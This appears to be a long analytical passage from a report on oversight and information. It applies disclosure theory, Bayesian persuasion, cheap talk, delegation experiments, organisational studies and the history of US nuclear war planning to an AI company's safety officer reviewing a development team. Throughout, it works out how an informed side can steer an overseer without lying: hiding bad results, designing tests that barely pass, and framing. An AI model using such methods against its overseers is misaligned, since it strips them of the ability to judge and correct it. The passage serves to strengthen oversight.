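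In both models the veto holder knows her own ideal, but more options do not help an overseer who cannot rank them. A team told to produce three options can add two that nobody would choose. She gains more by asking for an option whose worst outcome she can understand. Suppose the safety officer requests a trial with a few dozen customers, worth +0.1 if the model is safe and −0.2 if it is not. At a 72% chance of safety, the trial is worth about +0.02, while a full release is worth −1.8. If the trial also showed reliably whether the model was safe, she could then release only safe models, and her expected payoff would rise to about 0.74. However, a trial that small could easily miss a rare danger, so passing it might not justify a full release.

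## How can the informed side steer a decision without lying?

A development team can influence a safety officer's decision without making a false statement. It may leave out an unfavourable result, or choose a test that rarely produces one. This works less well when the officer knows the team's aims and its tests, because she can then often infer what is missing.

### Silence as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether buyers need a law forcing sellers to disclose what they know, or whether a ban on lying is enough. He imagined a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that can each hold from 0 to 100. The seller knows the number and may state a minimum or say nothing, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards.

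A seller with 100 apples will label the box, since buyers will then pay the full price. An unlabelled box therefore holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 gains by labelling his too, and the same reasoning applies to every number down to one. Only a seller with an empty box gains nothing from a label, so buyers can take a missing label to mean that the box is empty. A label saying "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Economists call this argument unravelling. Grossman concluded that under these conditions the seller discloses everything, even if he has no competitors and will never see the customer again.

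Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman or a regulated firm that chooses which data to show. The decision-maker adopts what he called "extreme skepticism", assuming that anyone who withholds information has very bad news. Suppose the safety officer knows that the team tested whether its model helps with cyberattacks, but the summary omits the result. She should assume that it was bad, and a team that expects her to do so might as well report it. Milgrom's argument requires that she can detect any withholding, which in effect means that the team must be able to prove it has reported everything it knows.

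### Evidence that may not exist

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors do not know whether the manager has any information to release.

House sales show how this protects a silent seller. Suppose surveyors score houses from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and buyers pay in proportion to the score they expect. A quarter of sellers never commissioned a survey and cannot prove it. Sellers with a score below about 33 then keep quiet. Half of the silent sellers have no survey and own houses that would average 50, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Buyers therefore expect about 33 from a silent seller, so a seller with a score of 40 gains by showing it and one with a score of 20 gains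 by hiding it. If only 4% of sellers had no survey, the cut-off would fall to about 17.

In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors may find out whether a firm has received information. The firm withholds information that falls below a cut-off, and this cut-off is lower when investors are more likely to find out. A rival advocate who knew about the evidence could have a similar effect.

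Now suppose the safety officer thinks a model is 95% likely to be safe, which is enough for her to approve it. There is a 50% chance that the team has run an extra test that shows for certain whether the model is safe. The team reports good results and hides bad ones. Out of 1,000 such models, it tests 500, reports that 475 are safe and hides the results for the 25 that are unsafe. The officer therefore gets no report on 525 models, the 25 unsafe ones and the 500 that were not tested. Of these, 475 are safe, or about 90.5%, which is still enough for her to approve them all, including the 25 that the team knows to be unsafe.

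If the team had tested 600 of the 1,000, a model without a report would be safe with probability 380/430, or about 88%, and she would refuse it. Refusing all such models would stop the 30 the team knew were unsafe, but also 380 safe ones it had not tested.

Silence can also have an innocent explanation when disclosure is costly, for example because it would reveal a security flaw to attackers. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) analyses both costly disclosure and the case in which investors cannot tell whether the manager is informed. In its model, the manager discloses only sufficiently good news. A manager deciding whether to disclose one piece of news must also consider that he may later learn another (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011).

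### Summaries of many results

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's findings. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that none of the others is better than the weakest one she saw.

Suppose the development team runs 20 independent tests, and each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The summary has room for only three scores, so the team lists its best, which are 95, 90 and 86. If the safety officer knows that there were 20 tests, she expects the other 17 scores to average 43 and puts the overall average at about 50. If she thinks the team ran only three tests, she puts the average at about 90. Milgrom suggested studying a buyer who does not know how many findings there are, but he did not pursue the idea.

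Knowing the number of tests helps her less if a single serious failure would make the model unsafe, because the worst of the 17 missing scores could be anything up to 86.

### Choosing the test

A team that has to report every result can still steer the decision by choosing which tests to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He must report the full outcome of his investigation to the judge, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With the investigation that suits him best, he gets 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows he designed it to raise convictions.

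The development team can do the same. As before, the safety officer gains 1 from a safe release and loses 9 from an unsafe one, so she approves only if she thinks the probability that the model is safe is at least 0.9. Her current estimate is 0.72, so she refuses without a test. The team wants approval whether or not the model is safe. With a perfectly accurate test, she would approve 72% of the time.

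The team wants every safe model to pass, since failing one would only lose an approval. It also wants unsafe models to pass, but each one that does makes a pass less convincing. If a fraction x of unsafe models pass, the probability that a model is safe once it has passed is

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.28x)

This is at least 0.9 as long as 0.72 + 0.28x is no more than 0.8. The largest possible x is therefore 0.08/0.28, or two-sevenths. Out of 1,000 models, all 720 safe ones pass and so do 80 of the 280 unsafe ones. The officer approves 800 models, a tenth of which are unsafe. Her expected payoff per model is

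0.72 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = 0

She does no better than if she had refused every model, whereas a fully revealing test would have given her 0.72. The test in the earlier example caught 80% of unsafe models and gave her about 0.22. This test catches only about 71%, but the team prefers it because it produces 24 more approvals per 1,000 models.

No test can win approval more than 80% of the time. The officer's beliefs after the test must average to her belief before it, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Here she ends up at 0.9 in 80% of cases and at 0 in the rest, which averages to her original 0.72. If she approved more often and still required at least 0.9 each time, the average would be higher than 0.72. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that a sender cannot gain more through other kinds of communication, such as selective disclosure or advice that nobody can check,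 as long as the receiver reasons correctly.

The team chooses a better test if the officer is harder to convince. In the table, she requires a probability of 0.7 if she loses 2 by refusing, and 0.99 if she loses 99 from an unsafe release.

| Probability of safety she requires | Unsafe models that pass the team's test | Approved per 1,000 | Unsafe among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | No test needed | 1,000 | 280 |
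| 0.90 | 28.6% | 800 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 2.6% | 727 | 7 |

An officer who thinks more like the team can therefore end up with less information. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that this can happen more generally when the two sides' preferences become more aligned.

The team may also be more confident than the officer that the model is safe. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies senders and receivers who start with different beliefs. If the team thinks the model is 95% likely to be safe, it expects a fully revealing test to win approval 95% of the time and the weaker test about 96% of the time, so it has little reason to choose the weaker test unless that test is cheaper or quicker.

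### When the overseer does not know the test's design

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver knows how the sender designed the test. They see medical research as an especially clear example, because major journals consider randomised trials only if researchers registered them before enrolling anyone. If the officer knows which test the team ran and can verify any result it shows her, the team gains nothing by hiding the result, since she will treat silence as a failing result. The informed side may still choose the design when it hires an outsider to run the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that tobacco companies commission outside studies on the health effects of smoking and can limit the studies' precision.

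An officer who is wrong about the test's design can do worse than if she had refused every model. Suppose she believes the test catches 80% of unsafe models, but it catches only half. She approves 860 of 1,000 models, 140 of them unsafe, and her average payoff is 0.72 − 1.26 = −0.54.

She might discover the mistake over time. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a receiver who has to learn the design through repeated dealings with the sender, and applies the analysis to safety alerts. But an AI company may release too few models for her to learn much from whether they cause harm. Five approved models in a row would all be safe 69% of the time if the test were as good as she believes, and still 41% of the time with the actual test.

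### Advice that nobody can check

So far, the informed side could withhold evidence but could not fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts research on verifiable disclosure with research on cheap talk, in which the sender can say anything without penalty. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's can then convey only a range that contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in their proof that such equilibria exist, but corrected it and confirmed the theorem.

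For example, the head teacher always wanted $10,000 more than his school needed. When the board could amend his request, it could learn only whether the school needed more or less than $30,000. With the range divided there, the board spends $15,000 if he says "less" and $65,000 if he says "more". If his school needs exactly $30,000, he wants $40,000, which is equally far from both. If it needs less than that, he prefers $15,000, and if it needs more, he prefers $65,000, so he tells the truth. If the board divided the range at $50,000 instead, it would spend $25,000 or $75,000. A head whose school needs $45,000 wants $55,000, which is closer to $75,000, so he would say "more" and the board could not believe him.

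Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works out how many different messages can be credible in this kind of case. The number p must satisfy

1/p + 2a(1 − p) > 0

where a is the gap between the two sides' ideal choices as a share of the whole range. For the head teacher, a is 0.1. Two messages are possible, since 0.5 − 0.2 is positive, but three are not, since 0.33 − 0.4 is negative. If he wanted only $5,000 extra, three messages would be credible, and if he wanted $1,000 extra, seven would be. At $25,000 or more, the board could learn nothing from him. With three messages, the board could tell whether the school needed less than 13 thousand, between 13 and 47, or more than 47. It learns most from a low request, because the head has little reason to understate the need.

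A development team's assurance that its model is ready has the same weakness. Suppose the team's private estimate that a model is safe is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The safety officer cannot check this estimate, and she will approve a release only if she thinks the model is at least 90% likely to be safe. If the team wants to release at 80% or above, its recommendation implies an average estimate of 90%, so she approves. If it wants to release at 60% or above, the average is only 80%. She then has to refuse even when the team is 99% sure, because a team at 60% would give her the same assurance.

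Even when some messages could be credible, the sender and receiver may fail to use them. Dean notes that there is always an equilibrium in which the sender chooses messages at random and the receiver ignores them.

### Framing and option menus

Framing means presenting the same facts in a way that favours one choice. These models cover it only partly, because Bayesian persuasion concerns decision-makers who understand where their information comes from and respond to it rationally (Kamenica, 2019).

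Suppose a new model gives dangerous help in 4 of 200 trials, while the company's previous model did so in 8 of 200. The team can truthfully describe this as half the old rate or as four failures where there should have been none. A rational officer who has all the numbers would make the same choice under either description. If she hears only "half the old rate", she doesn't know how often the new model fails, and she can ask for that number or treat its absence as bad news.

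The baseline from which she counts gains and losses should not affect her decision either. Suppose the team describes every outcome as worth 2 more than before, so that a safe release is worth 3, an unsafe one −7 and a refusal 2. Approval is then worth 10p − 7, which is at least 2 when p is 0.9 or more, the same threshold as before. If she approves more readily when the team calls refusal "losing a customer" than when it calls approval "keeping a customer", the explanation must be psychological.

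The claim that decoy options steer decisions also needs psychological evidence. An estate agent who wants to sell a particular flat might first show the buyers a darker one at the same price. They would never choose the darker flat, so if they know the market, seeing it should not change how they rank the others. Buyers new to the town might reasonably learn from it what their money usually buys, though they should allow for the fact that the agent chose it. But if the flat the agent wants to sell just looks brighter by comparison, the rational models cannot explain the effect. Leaving out a good option can work even on a perfectly rational overseer who does not know that it exists.

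Summaries that leave out uncertainty can mislead a rational overseer too. A team can truthfully write that it found no dangerous answers whether it ran 30 trials or 3,000. But a model that gives a dangerous answer one time in 50 has about a 55% chance of getting through 30 trials without one, and almost no chance of getting through 3,000, so the officer should ask for the number of trials.

She also needs to know whether more work could resolve the uncertainty. Suppose the team reports that a model is 93% likely to be safe. Approving it now is worth 10 × 0.93 − 9, or 0.3. If another week of tests would settle whether it is safe, waiting is worth 0.93 minus the loss from the delay. If no available test would help, she gains nothing by waiting, yet the team would report the same 93%.

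### When the overseer misjudges the sender's motives

Reading silence sceptically depends on knowing what the sender wants. A development team that wants a quick release has a reason to hide bad results, but one that wants a larger security budget has a reason to hide good ones. If the safety officer doesn't know which kind of team she is dealing with, she cannot tell whether a missing result was good or bad. She may also fail to think about motives at all. If apple buyers assumed that an unlabelled box held the average of 50, every seller with fewer than 50 apples would keep quiet. Experiments are needed to show whether people discount silence as the theory predicts.

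An overseer who puts too much trust in advice it can't verify hands control to the adviser. Suppose the school board wrongly believes that the head teacher has no bias, so it spends whatever he asks for. The outcome is the same as if the board had let him decide. If he wants only $10,000 more than the school needs, this is better for the board than amending his requests. But if he wants $40,000 more, the board will overspend by that amount every time, and it would do better to ignore him and always spend $50,000.

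## What do experiments and data from organisations show?

The museum director approved the curator's proposal whenever her own research failed, and the curator did less research when the director did more. Researchers have tested whether people behave this way, mostly by watching students play games for small sums of money or by studying officials and managers who make routine decisions.

### The model as a card game

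Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a computer game. Their 504 subjects were mostly students in Zurich, who earned about $35 for an hour's play in the main sessions. Each pair of principal and agent had to end up with one of 36 cards. One card was face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and the rest paid nothing. A face-down card picked at random paid about 2 points on average, so the face-up card was the better choice for players who didn't know what the others paid.

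The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose the card or give it to the agent. Both players then paid for a chance of learning what every card was worth. A 50% chance cost 6.25 points and certainty cost 25. The player without the right to choose could recommend a card but could not prove what it was worth. Each person played ten rounds, with a new random partner each time.

Principals who had kept the right to choose but learned nothing about the cards followed the agent's recommendation 94% of the time, which is the rubber-stamping that Aghion and Tirole predicted. Agents who knew the cards nearly always recommended their own favourite, and principals who knew them always chose their own.

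However, the agent's favourite always earned the principal at least 20 points, twice as much as the fallback. An agent who had learned nothing almost always recommended the face-up card, since a blind guess would have lost him points too. A development team that gains from releasing even an unsafe model has no such reason to hold back. We therefore can't learn from the game whether people would also approve unseen proposals that they ought to refuse.

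Each player earned 40 points from their own favourite. Fehr and colleagues varied how many points each player earned from the other's favourite, which changed how closely the players' interests matched. The table gives the results, with the model's predictions in brackets. The search columns show the average chance of learning the cards that each player bought when the principal kept control. The agent's share of choices follows from those averages if principals accept every recommendation.

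| Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Principal's search | Agent's search | Agent's share of choices | Principals who delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 56% (55%) | 23% (25%) | 15% (17%) | 16% (0%) |
| 20 | 20 | 66% (55%) | 14% (25%) | 7% (17%) | 14% (0%) |
| 35 | 35 | 48% (45%) | 27% (35%) | 22% (30%) | 36% (100%) |
| 35 | 20 | 58% (45%) | 17% (35%) | 11% (30%) | 43% (100%) |

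Principals searched about 8 points less when the agent's preferred option was worth more to them, close to the 10 points the model predicts. Overseers seem to check less when they expect to like what the better-informed party wants. Principals also delegated more often in that case, though far less often than they should have.

The amounts of searching fit the model less well. Principals with control generally searched more than the model predicts and agents searched less, so agents had less real authority than in theory. Overseers may not keep as much real authority as these principals did, because learning was easy in the game. A safety officer may have no practical way to get even a 50% chance of understanding a new AI model.

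### People who stop searching

Many players without the right to choose did not search at all. Agents in this position chose not to search between 29% and 50% of the time, depending on the payoffs, although a 5% chance of learning the cards cost only 0.06 points. Principals who had given up control behaved similarly, choosing not to search between 37% and 54% of the time.

Resentment at not being trusted is an unlikely explanation for the agents' behaviour. To test it, Fehr and colleagues ran a version of the game in which a virtual coin toss decided who had control. The agents' search levels did not differ detectably from those in the ordinary game.

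These results support the worry that a safety officer whom the chief executive can override will stop gathering information. The effect in the laboratory was stronger than Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, since many people gave up searching even when a little searching cost almost nothing and would have left them better off.

The results give less support to the idea that a subordinate's extra initiative makes up for a superior's lack of attention. According to the model, an agent who expects the principal to search 10 points less should search 6 points more, but agents in the experiment searched only 1.6 points more. If the museum's curator responded as weakly relative to the model's prediction for him, doubling the director's cost of learning would reduce her payoff from 0.391 to about 0.337, instead of to 0.389. She would then have a good reason to avoid overload. The estimate of 1.6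 is rough because it comes from comparing agents with different expectations, and Fehr and colleagues did not pay players for stating their expectations accurately.

### Reluctance to give up control

When the agent's favourite option paid the principal 35 points, the principal would have earned more on average by delegating. Principals who delegated earned 30% more than those who kept control in one version of the game and 45% more in the other. These principals had chosen to delegate, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. But Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search. Based on those expectations, most principals who kept control would have gained by delegating.

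More practice helped only a little. In a 50-round version with a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated in only 57% of the last 25 rounds.

Part of the explanation seems to be that people dislike being overruled. A principal who had delegated was less likely to do so again if she had found her favourite card and the agent had picked his own instead. She got the same number of points as a principal who had found nothing and received the agent's favourite, yet she reacted differently. In another version, principals who delegated could not search or make recommendations, so nobody could overrule them. Principals delegated 67% of the time in this version, compared with 41% when the agent could overrule them, even though delegation was more profitable when they could be overruled. Fehr and colleagues suggest that principals were trying to avoid regret, since a principal who knows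 her best card also knows that she could have had it.

Regret cannot explain why principals kept a third of decisions even when nobody could overrule them. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people value the right to decide for its own sake. They found the point at which each principal was indifferent between keeping the right and delegating it. They then asked the principals to value the two resulting gambles as ordinary lotteries, with no right to decide attached. Most principals had demanded a better gamble before they would give up control.

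A chief executive might therefore refuse to give a safety officer a binding veto even if the company would benefit. Overseers may also value the right to sign off on decisions that others have really made. These experiments did not test that, because a player with the right to choose could always pay for a good chance of choosing well.

### Silence from people with something to hide

Grossman and Milgrom predicted that a sceptical audience would force the informed side to disclose everything. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver or say nothing. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence.

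The senders anticipated this and withheld information because they expected it to work. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

Even a little too much trust can mislead the receiver. Suppose a model's score on a test is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the development team always knows it. If the safety officer assumes that any unreported score is 2.5, teams with a 1 or a 2 will stay quiet. Those scores average 1.5, one point below her estimate.

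A safety officer may never get that feedback, because her company releases few models and a hidden flaw may not cause a visible incident for years. She could easily conclude that the missing results were harmless.

However, an officer can ask whether the team ran a particular test, and she may know the team well enough to notice when its reports become shorter. A player in a laboratory may not be able to do either. The experiment is therefore best read as evidence about people who receive incomplete information and do not follow up.

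### Autonomy for procurement officers in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The researchers shifted authority over purchases from the officers' monitors to the officers and also introduced financial incentives.

Autonomy alone lowered the prices that officers paid by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Performance pay had little effect overall, but it worked where the monitor did not cause delays. This may be because a bonus can only improve what the officer controls, and working harder cannot get him a good price if someone else holds up the purchase.

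Records of how officers used their time provide some support for Aghion and Tirole's view that autonomy encourages initiative. Bandiera and colleagues found that officers with more autonomy spent more time on procurement. However, the extra time lowered prices only where monitors had been causing delays.

The museum director was checking on her own behalf, but a government monitor, like those in the experiment, is another employee with interests of his own. Bandiera and colleagues argued that the best division of authority depends on whose interests are closer to the organisation's goals, the front-line worker's or the monitor's. Suppose an officer left alone would overpay by 5%. A monitor reduces this to 2%, but his delays add 10% to the price. The government then pays 12% too much with the monitor and 5% too much without him.

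The same could be true of an AI safety reviewer who delays harmless releases to avoid blame. A company that wants to weaken its safety reviews could cite the Punjab result, but the comparison has limits. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, recommends combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. A later audit can reveal that an officer overpaid for supplies and discourage him from doing it again, but an audit after the release of a dangerous AI model may come too late to prevent the harm.

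The results could also change over time if different people apply for the jobs. VoxDev notes that more autonomy might attract dishonest procurement officers, but might also attract better applicants for monitor positions.

### What reaches the top of a bank or company

The person who approves a loan often relies on a file that someone else prepared. In *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (2009), José Liberti and Atif Mian studied such files at a large bank in Argentina. They compared how strongly approval decisions depended on objective facts, such as a firm's accounts, and on subjective judgements, such as the loan officer's view of its management. When the file went to someone further up the hierarchy, the decision depended less on subjective judgements and more on objective facts.

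This fits the theory that superiors give less weight to soft information, which they cannot verify. It also suggests that a warning may be discounted even when nobody conceals anything. An engineer may write down a bad feeling about a model's behaviour, and a board three levels above her may give it almost no weight beside a table of test scores. Liberti and Mian found that the effect of hierarchy was weaker when the person who collected the information dealt more often with the person who decided. However, banks can learn which borrowers default, so they have a better chance than an AI company of discovering whose judgement deserves attention.

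In *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms* (2015), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs about delegation. Chief executives delegated more in large or complex firms, and less when they knew a lot about the project. They were least willing to share decisions about mergers and acquisitions. These findings agree with Aghion and Tirole's predictions about overload, knowledge and the importance of the decision to the superior.

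A survey like this cannot easily measure real authority. A chief executive may sincerely report that he decides on every acquisition, even though his staff chose the two targets he considered. The answers are better evidence of who has the right to decide, or believes he has it, than of who controls the result.

### Boards that management can keep in the dark

Outside directors depend less on a company's chief executive than its own managers do, but they usually know less about the business. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira analysed this trade-off in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). In their model, a board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells the board more, he gets better advice, but the board can also interfere more effectively. He may therefore tell an independent board less, because it monitors him more strictly.

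Suppose the chief executive gains 2 from good advice and loses 10 if he loses control of a decision. If briefing a friendly board raises the chance of interference by 10 percentage points, his expected loss is 1, so he briefs it. If briefing an independent board raises that chance by 30 percentage points, his expected loss is 3, so he keeps quiet. The curator withheld his old notes from the museum director for much the same reason.

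Shareholders can be better off with a friendlier board, but only if the board relies on the chief executive for information. An independent board that could get the facts elsewhere could be both tough and informed.

Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas examined whether outside directors improve company performance in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). They used American rules from the early 2000s that forced some companies to add outside directors, because companies in trouble may choose to appoint more outsiders, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Performance improved at companies where information was easy for outsiders to obtain and worsened where it was hard. They judged this by measures such as how many financial analysts followed the company and how much the analysts' forecasts differed.

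The result is consistent with the idea that independence is useful only together with knowledge. But it does not show that executives withheld information, because the outsiders may have understood less than insiders would have, even with a full briefing. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas also measured how well the company performed, and a board can serve shareholders well while overlooking harm to other people.

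The finding is still discouraging for an AI company. Analysts can estimate a retailer's sales from public data, but they have few ways to study an unreleased model. If the company adds independent directors without giving them another source of information, the board could become more willing to object but less able to judge when it should.

### Rare and severe harms

Students who play with strangers for small sums differ from safety officers in ways that could change the results in either direction. A safety officer has more at stake and more time to learn, which might make her more careful. She also has colleagues to disappoint and a job to lose, whereas nobody in the card game punished a principal for ignoring a recommendation.

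Fehr and colleagues also ran a version of the card game in which one player searched and chose a card while a second, passive player received a payment that depended on the choice. The active players' search levels could not be distinguished from those of people playing alone. This is consistent with the worry that an overseer will investigate only as much as her own interests justify. The passive player had only a small payment at stake, though, and people might take more care if a mistake could injure someone.

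Researchers can also collect many observations of loan defaults and procurement prices, while serious accidents are rare. Suppose better oversight halves the chance that releasing an AI model causes a serious accident, from 2% to 1%. A researcher would need about 2,300 releases under each form of oversight to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Frontier developers together release far fewer models than that, so evidence about release decisions has to come largely from detailed records of individual cases, including what the overseer knew and what the informed side could have told her.

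## How do military staffs shape civilian leaders' choices?

An American president has formal authority over the armed forces, but he usually cannot judge for himself whether a landing would succeed or how many soldiers a province needs. His military staff knows more about both and writes the plans he chooses from. Governments keep detailed records of decisions about war and sometimes declassify them, so historians can compare what a president knew with what his staff could have told him.

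### From guidance to recommendation

In principle, a president or minister starts by stating a goal and setting limits, such as a deadline or a border that troops may not cross. Planners work out what forces and supplies this would take and draft several courses of action. Under American joint planning doctrine, they keep only those that are adequate, feasible, acceptable, complete and clearly different from the others. They then test these against an imagined enemy, compare them and recommend one. The recommendation usually passes through the regional commander, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services and their chairman) and the secretary of defense before it reaches the president.

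By the time a president sees the military's options, planners have dropped others that he never hears about. They may have had good reasons, but he would find it hard to tell. If they say that a port needs three weeks to unload a brigade, he cannot check this from the White House, and that estimate may rule out the option he would have liked best.

Civilian leaders and military officers often disagree about whether guidance or options should come first. Davidson's *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making* (2013) examined the recurring frustration between presidents and their military advisers. Jim Golby, in The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017), summarises her argument as being that civilians ask for options before giving clear guidance, while officers expect clear guidance before developing options. Davidson and two co-authors added in the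 Council on Foreign Relations' *Mending the Broken Dialogue* that civilians expect to discuss several options within a short time.

Civilian leaders and military planners each have good reason to want the other to go first. Suppose a president would try to secure a whole country if that took 20,000 troops, but would secure only the capital if the whole country took 100,000. He needs an estimate before he can choose a goal, and the planners need to know his goal before they can make a careful estimate. If the planners go first, they have to guess his goal, and everyone may then start from that guess.

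### A nuclear plan built to be carried out whole

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the American plan for nuclear war. The first version, SIOP-62, combined the bombers and missiles of all the services in one massive attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The historian David Rosenberg traced the plan's origins in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), and Burr (2004) published many of the documents behind it in *The Creation of SIOP-62*.

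In November 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, heard a study of a war in which the United States dropped a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. The study appalled him, and he asked for a comparison of different target lists. The study group concluded that the United States would prevail only if it struck an "optimum mix" of military targets and cities. Eisenhower approved the mix in February 1960, though he was still worried about overkill.

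The services then argued over who should write the plan. The Air Force wanted its Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran most of the long-range nuclear forces, to write it. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, warned Eisenhower that the Joint Chiefs would find it very hard to review a plan that another agency had written. The secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, apparently saw SAC's computers as an important reason for putting the planners at its headquarters, and Eisenhower agreed. Two months later, a Navy investigation found that SAC used computers for less than 5% of its targeting work. The Navy was a rival and wanted to find this, but nobody seems to have checked SAC's claim about its computers before the decision.

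The guidance also contained technical numbers that mattered more than they appeared to. Planners aimed for a 90% probability of severe damage to the most important targets. In February 1961, the Pentagon's research director, Herbert York, told the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, that a 70% standard would halve the force required and a 99% standard would double it. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same answer. If one weapon has a 68% chance of destroying a target, two independent weapons have a 90% chance and four have 99%. Someone approving the 90% figure might have thought it prudent without realising how many extra weapons it required.

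The planners also counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation. Their rules called for three 80-kiloton weapons against a city like Nagasaki, although the bomb dropped there in 1945 yielded 22 kilotons. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose figures Burr cites, found an estimate that an attack by the whole force would kill 285 million people.

In November 1960, Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to examine the plan. SAC cooperated only because Kistiakowsky had a letter from Eisenhower giving him sweeping authority. Kistiakowsky reported that the planners' methods could lead to overkill and unjustified demands for more weapons, but he still recommended putting the plan into effect as the best available. Eisenhower told an aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He had the right to refuse it and an adviser who understood it, but he was about to leave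 office and nobody had prepared an alternative. Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved the plan in December.

John F. Kennedy inherited a nuclear war plan. On 13 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, he received a briefing on it, whose text survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). The plan's 14 options differed in how long the forces had to prepare, and choosing between them did not let Kennedy choose a different kind of war. Under Option 1, the United States would immediately launch 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. Under Option 14, after at least 14 hours of preparation, it would launch 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons.

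The briefing did mention that Kennedy could spare most targets in Eastern Europe and order the forces not to attack cities directly. But the Joint Chiefs warned that carrying out only part of the plan involved "grave risks". Later bombers relied on earlier strikes to destroy air defences, weapons held back might not survive, and nobody could quickly rework the plan once an attack had begun. About 800 of the 1,000 or so aiming points were military, and many were close to cities. The Soviets might therefore mistake a limited attack for a total one, and fallout would kill many millions anyway.

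Some of these objections would have applied to any plan at the time, because many weapons were vulnerable on the ground. Others followed from the way SAC had written this one. Its planners had scheduled the bombers so that they depended on each other, and a smaller attack with its own routes and timing might have avoided this problem.

Kennedy's advisers had been trying to get alternatives for months. McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs about multiple options in May. Lemnitzer, their chairman, replied in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* that the Chiefs shared the aim of greater control, but that a large number of options would cause confusion during an all-out attack. He promised some new options in the next version, SIOP-63, and recommended no definitive action until the government had approved a new statement of basic national security policy.

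Kennedy's administration never approved a national security policy statement. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, McNamara reportedly decided that a finished paper was not worth six to eight weeks of argument in the Pentagon. Kennedy withdrew the 1959 statement in January 1963. The civilians' reluctance to write down their policy had given the Chiefs a reason to wait.

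The White House aide Carl Kaysen worked out his own alternative, a limited surprise attack on the Soviet Union's few long-range missiles. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) links this work to a list of questions that Kennedy sent to SAC's commander, General Thomas Power. Kennedy asked whether the president could stop the attack if the enemy surrendered, whether he could exclude whole areas, and what would happen after a launch on a false alarm. The list appears in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, by Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative. Taylor also wanted to know whether flexibility would only make an attack less effective or would make the option useless.

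The surviving record of Kennedy's meeting with Power the next day contains few answers to these questions. Lemnitzer wrote in October that SIOP-62 was far better than anything before it. Burr concluded that Lemnitzer's tacit rejection of Kaysen's idea left Kennedy with no military alternative to a massive attack. Kennedy was already corresponding privately with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to find a settlement, so he did not have to choose any of the military's options.

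SIOP-63 took effect in 1962. It allowed more targets to be spared, but one insider later described its options as "five choices for massive retaliation". Burr dates the first fundamental change in the structure of these options to the late 1970s.

Military opinion was divided, however. Army and Navy leaders complained about fallout and excessive damage. Kaplan reported that David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked Power whether the United States could avoid attacking China if China was not in the war. Power replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, because "it would really screw up the plan". A president could learn about the plan's faults from officers outside SAC, much as Weber's monarch used one expert to check another. But none of those officers could quickly supply a replacement plan.

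### The Joint Chiefs and the landing in Cuba

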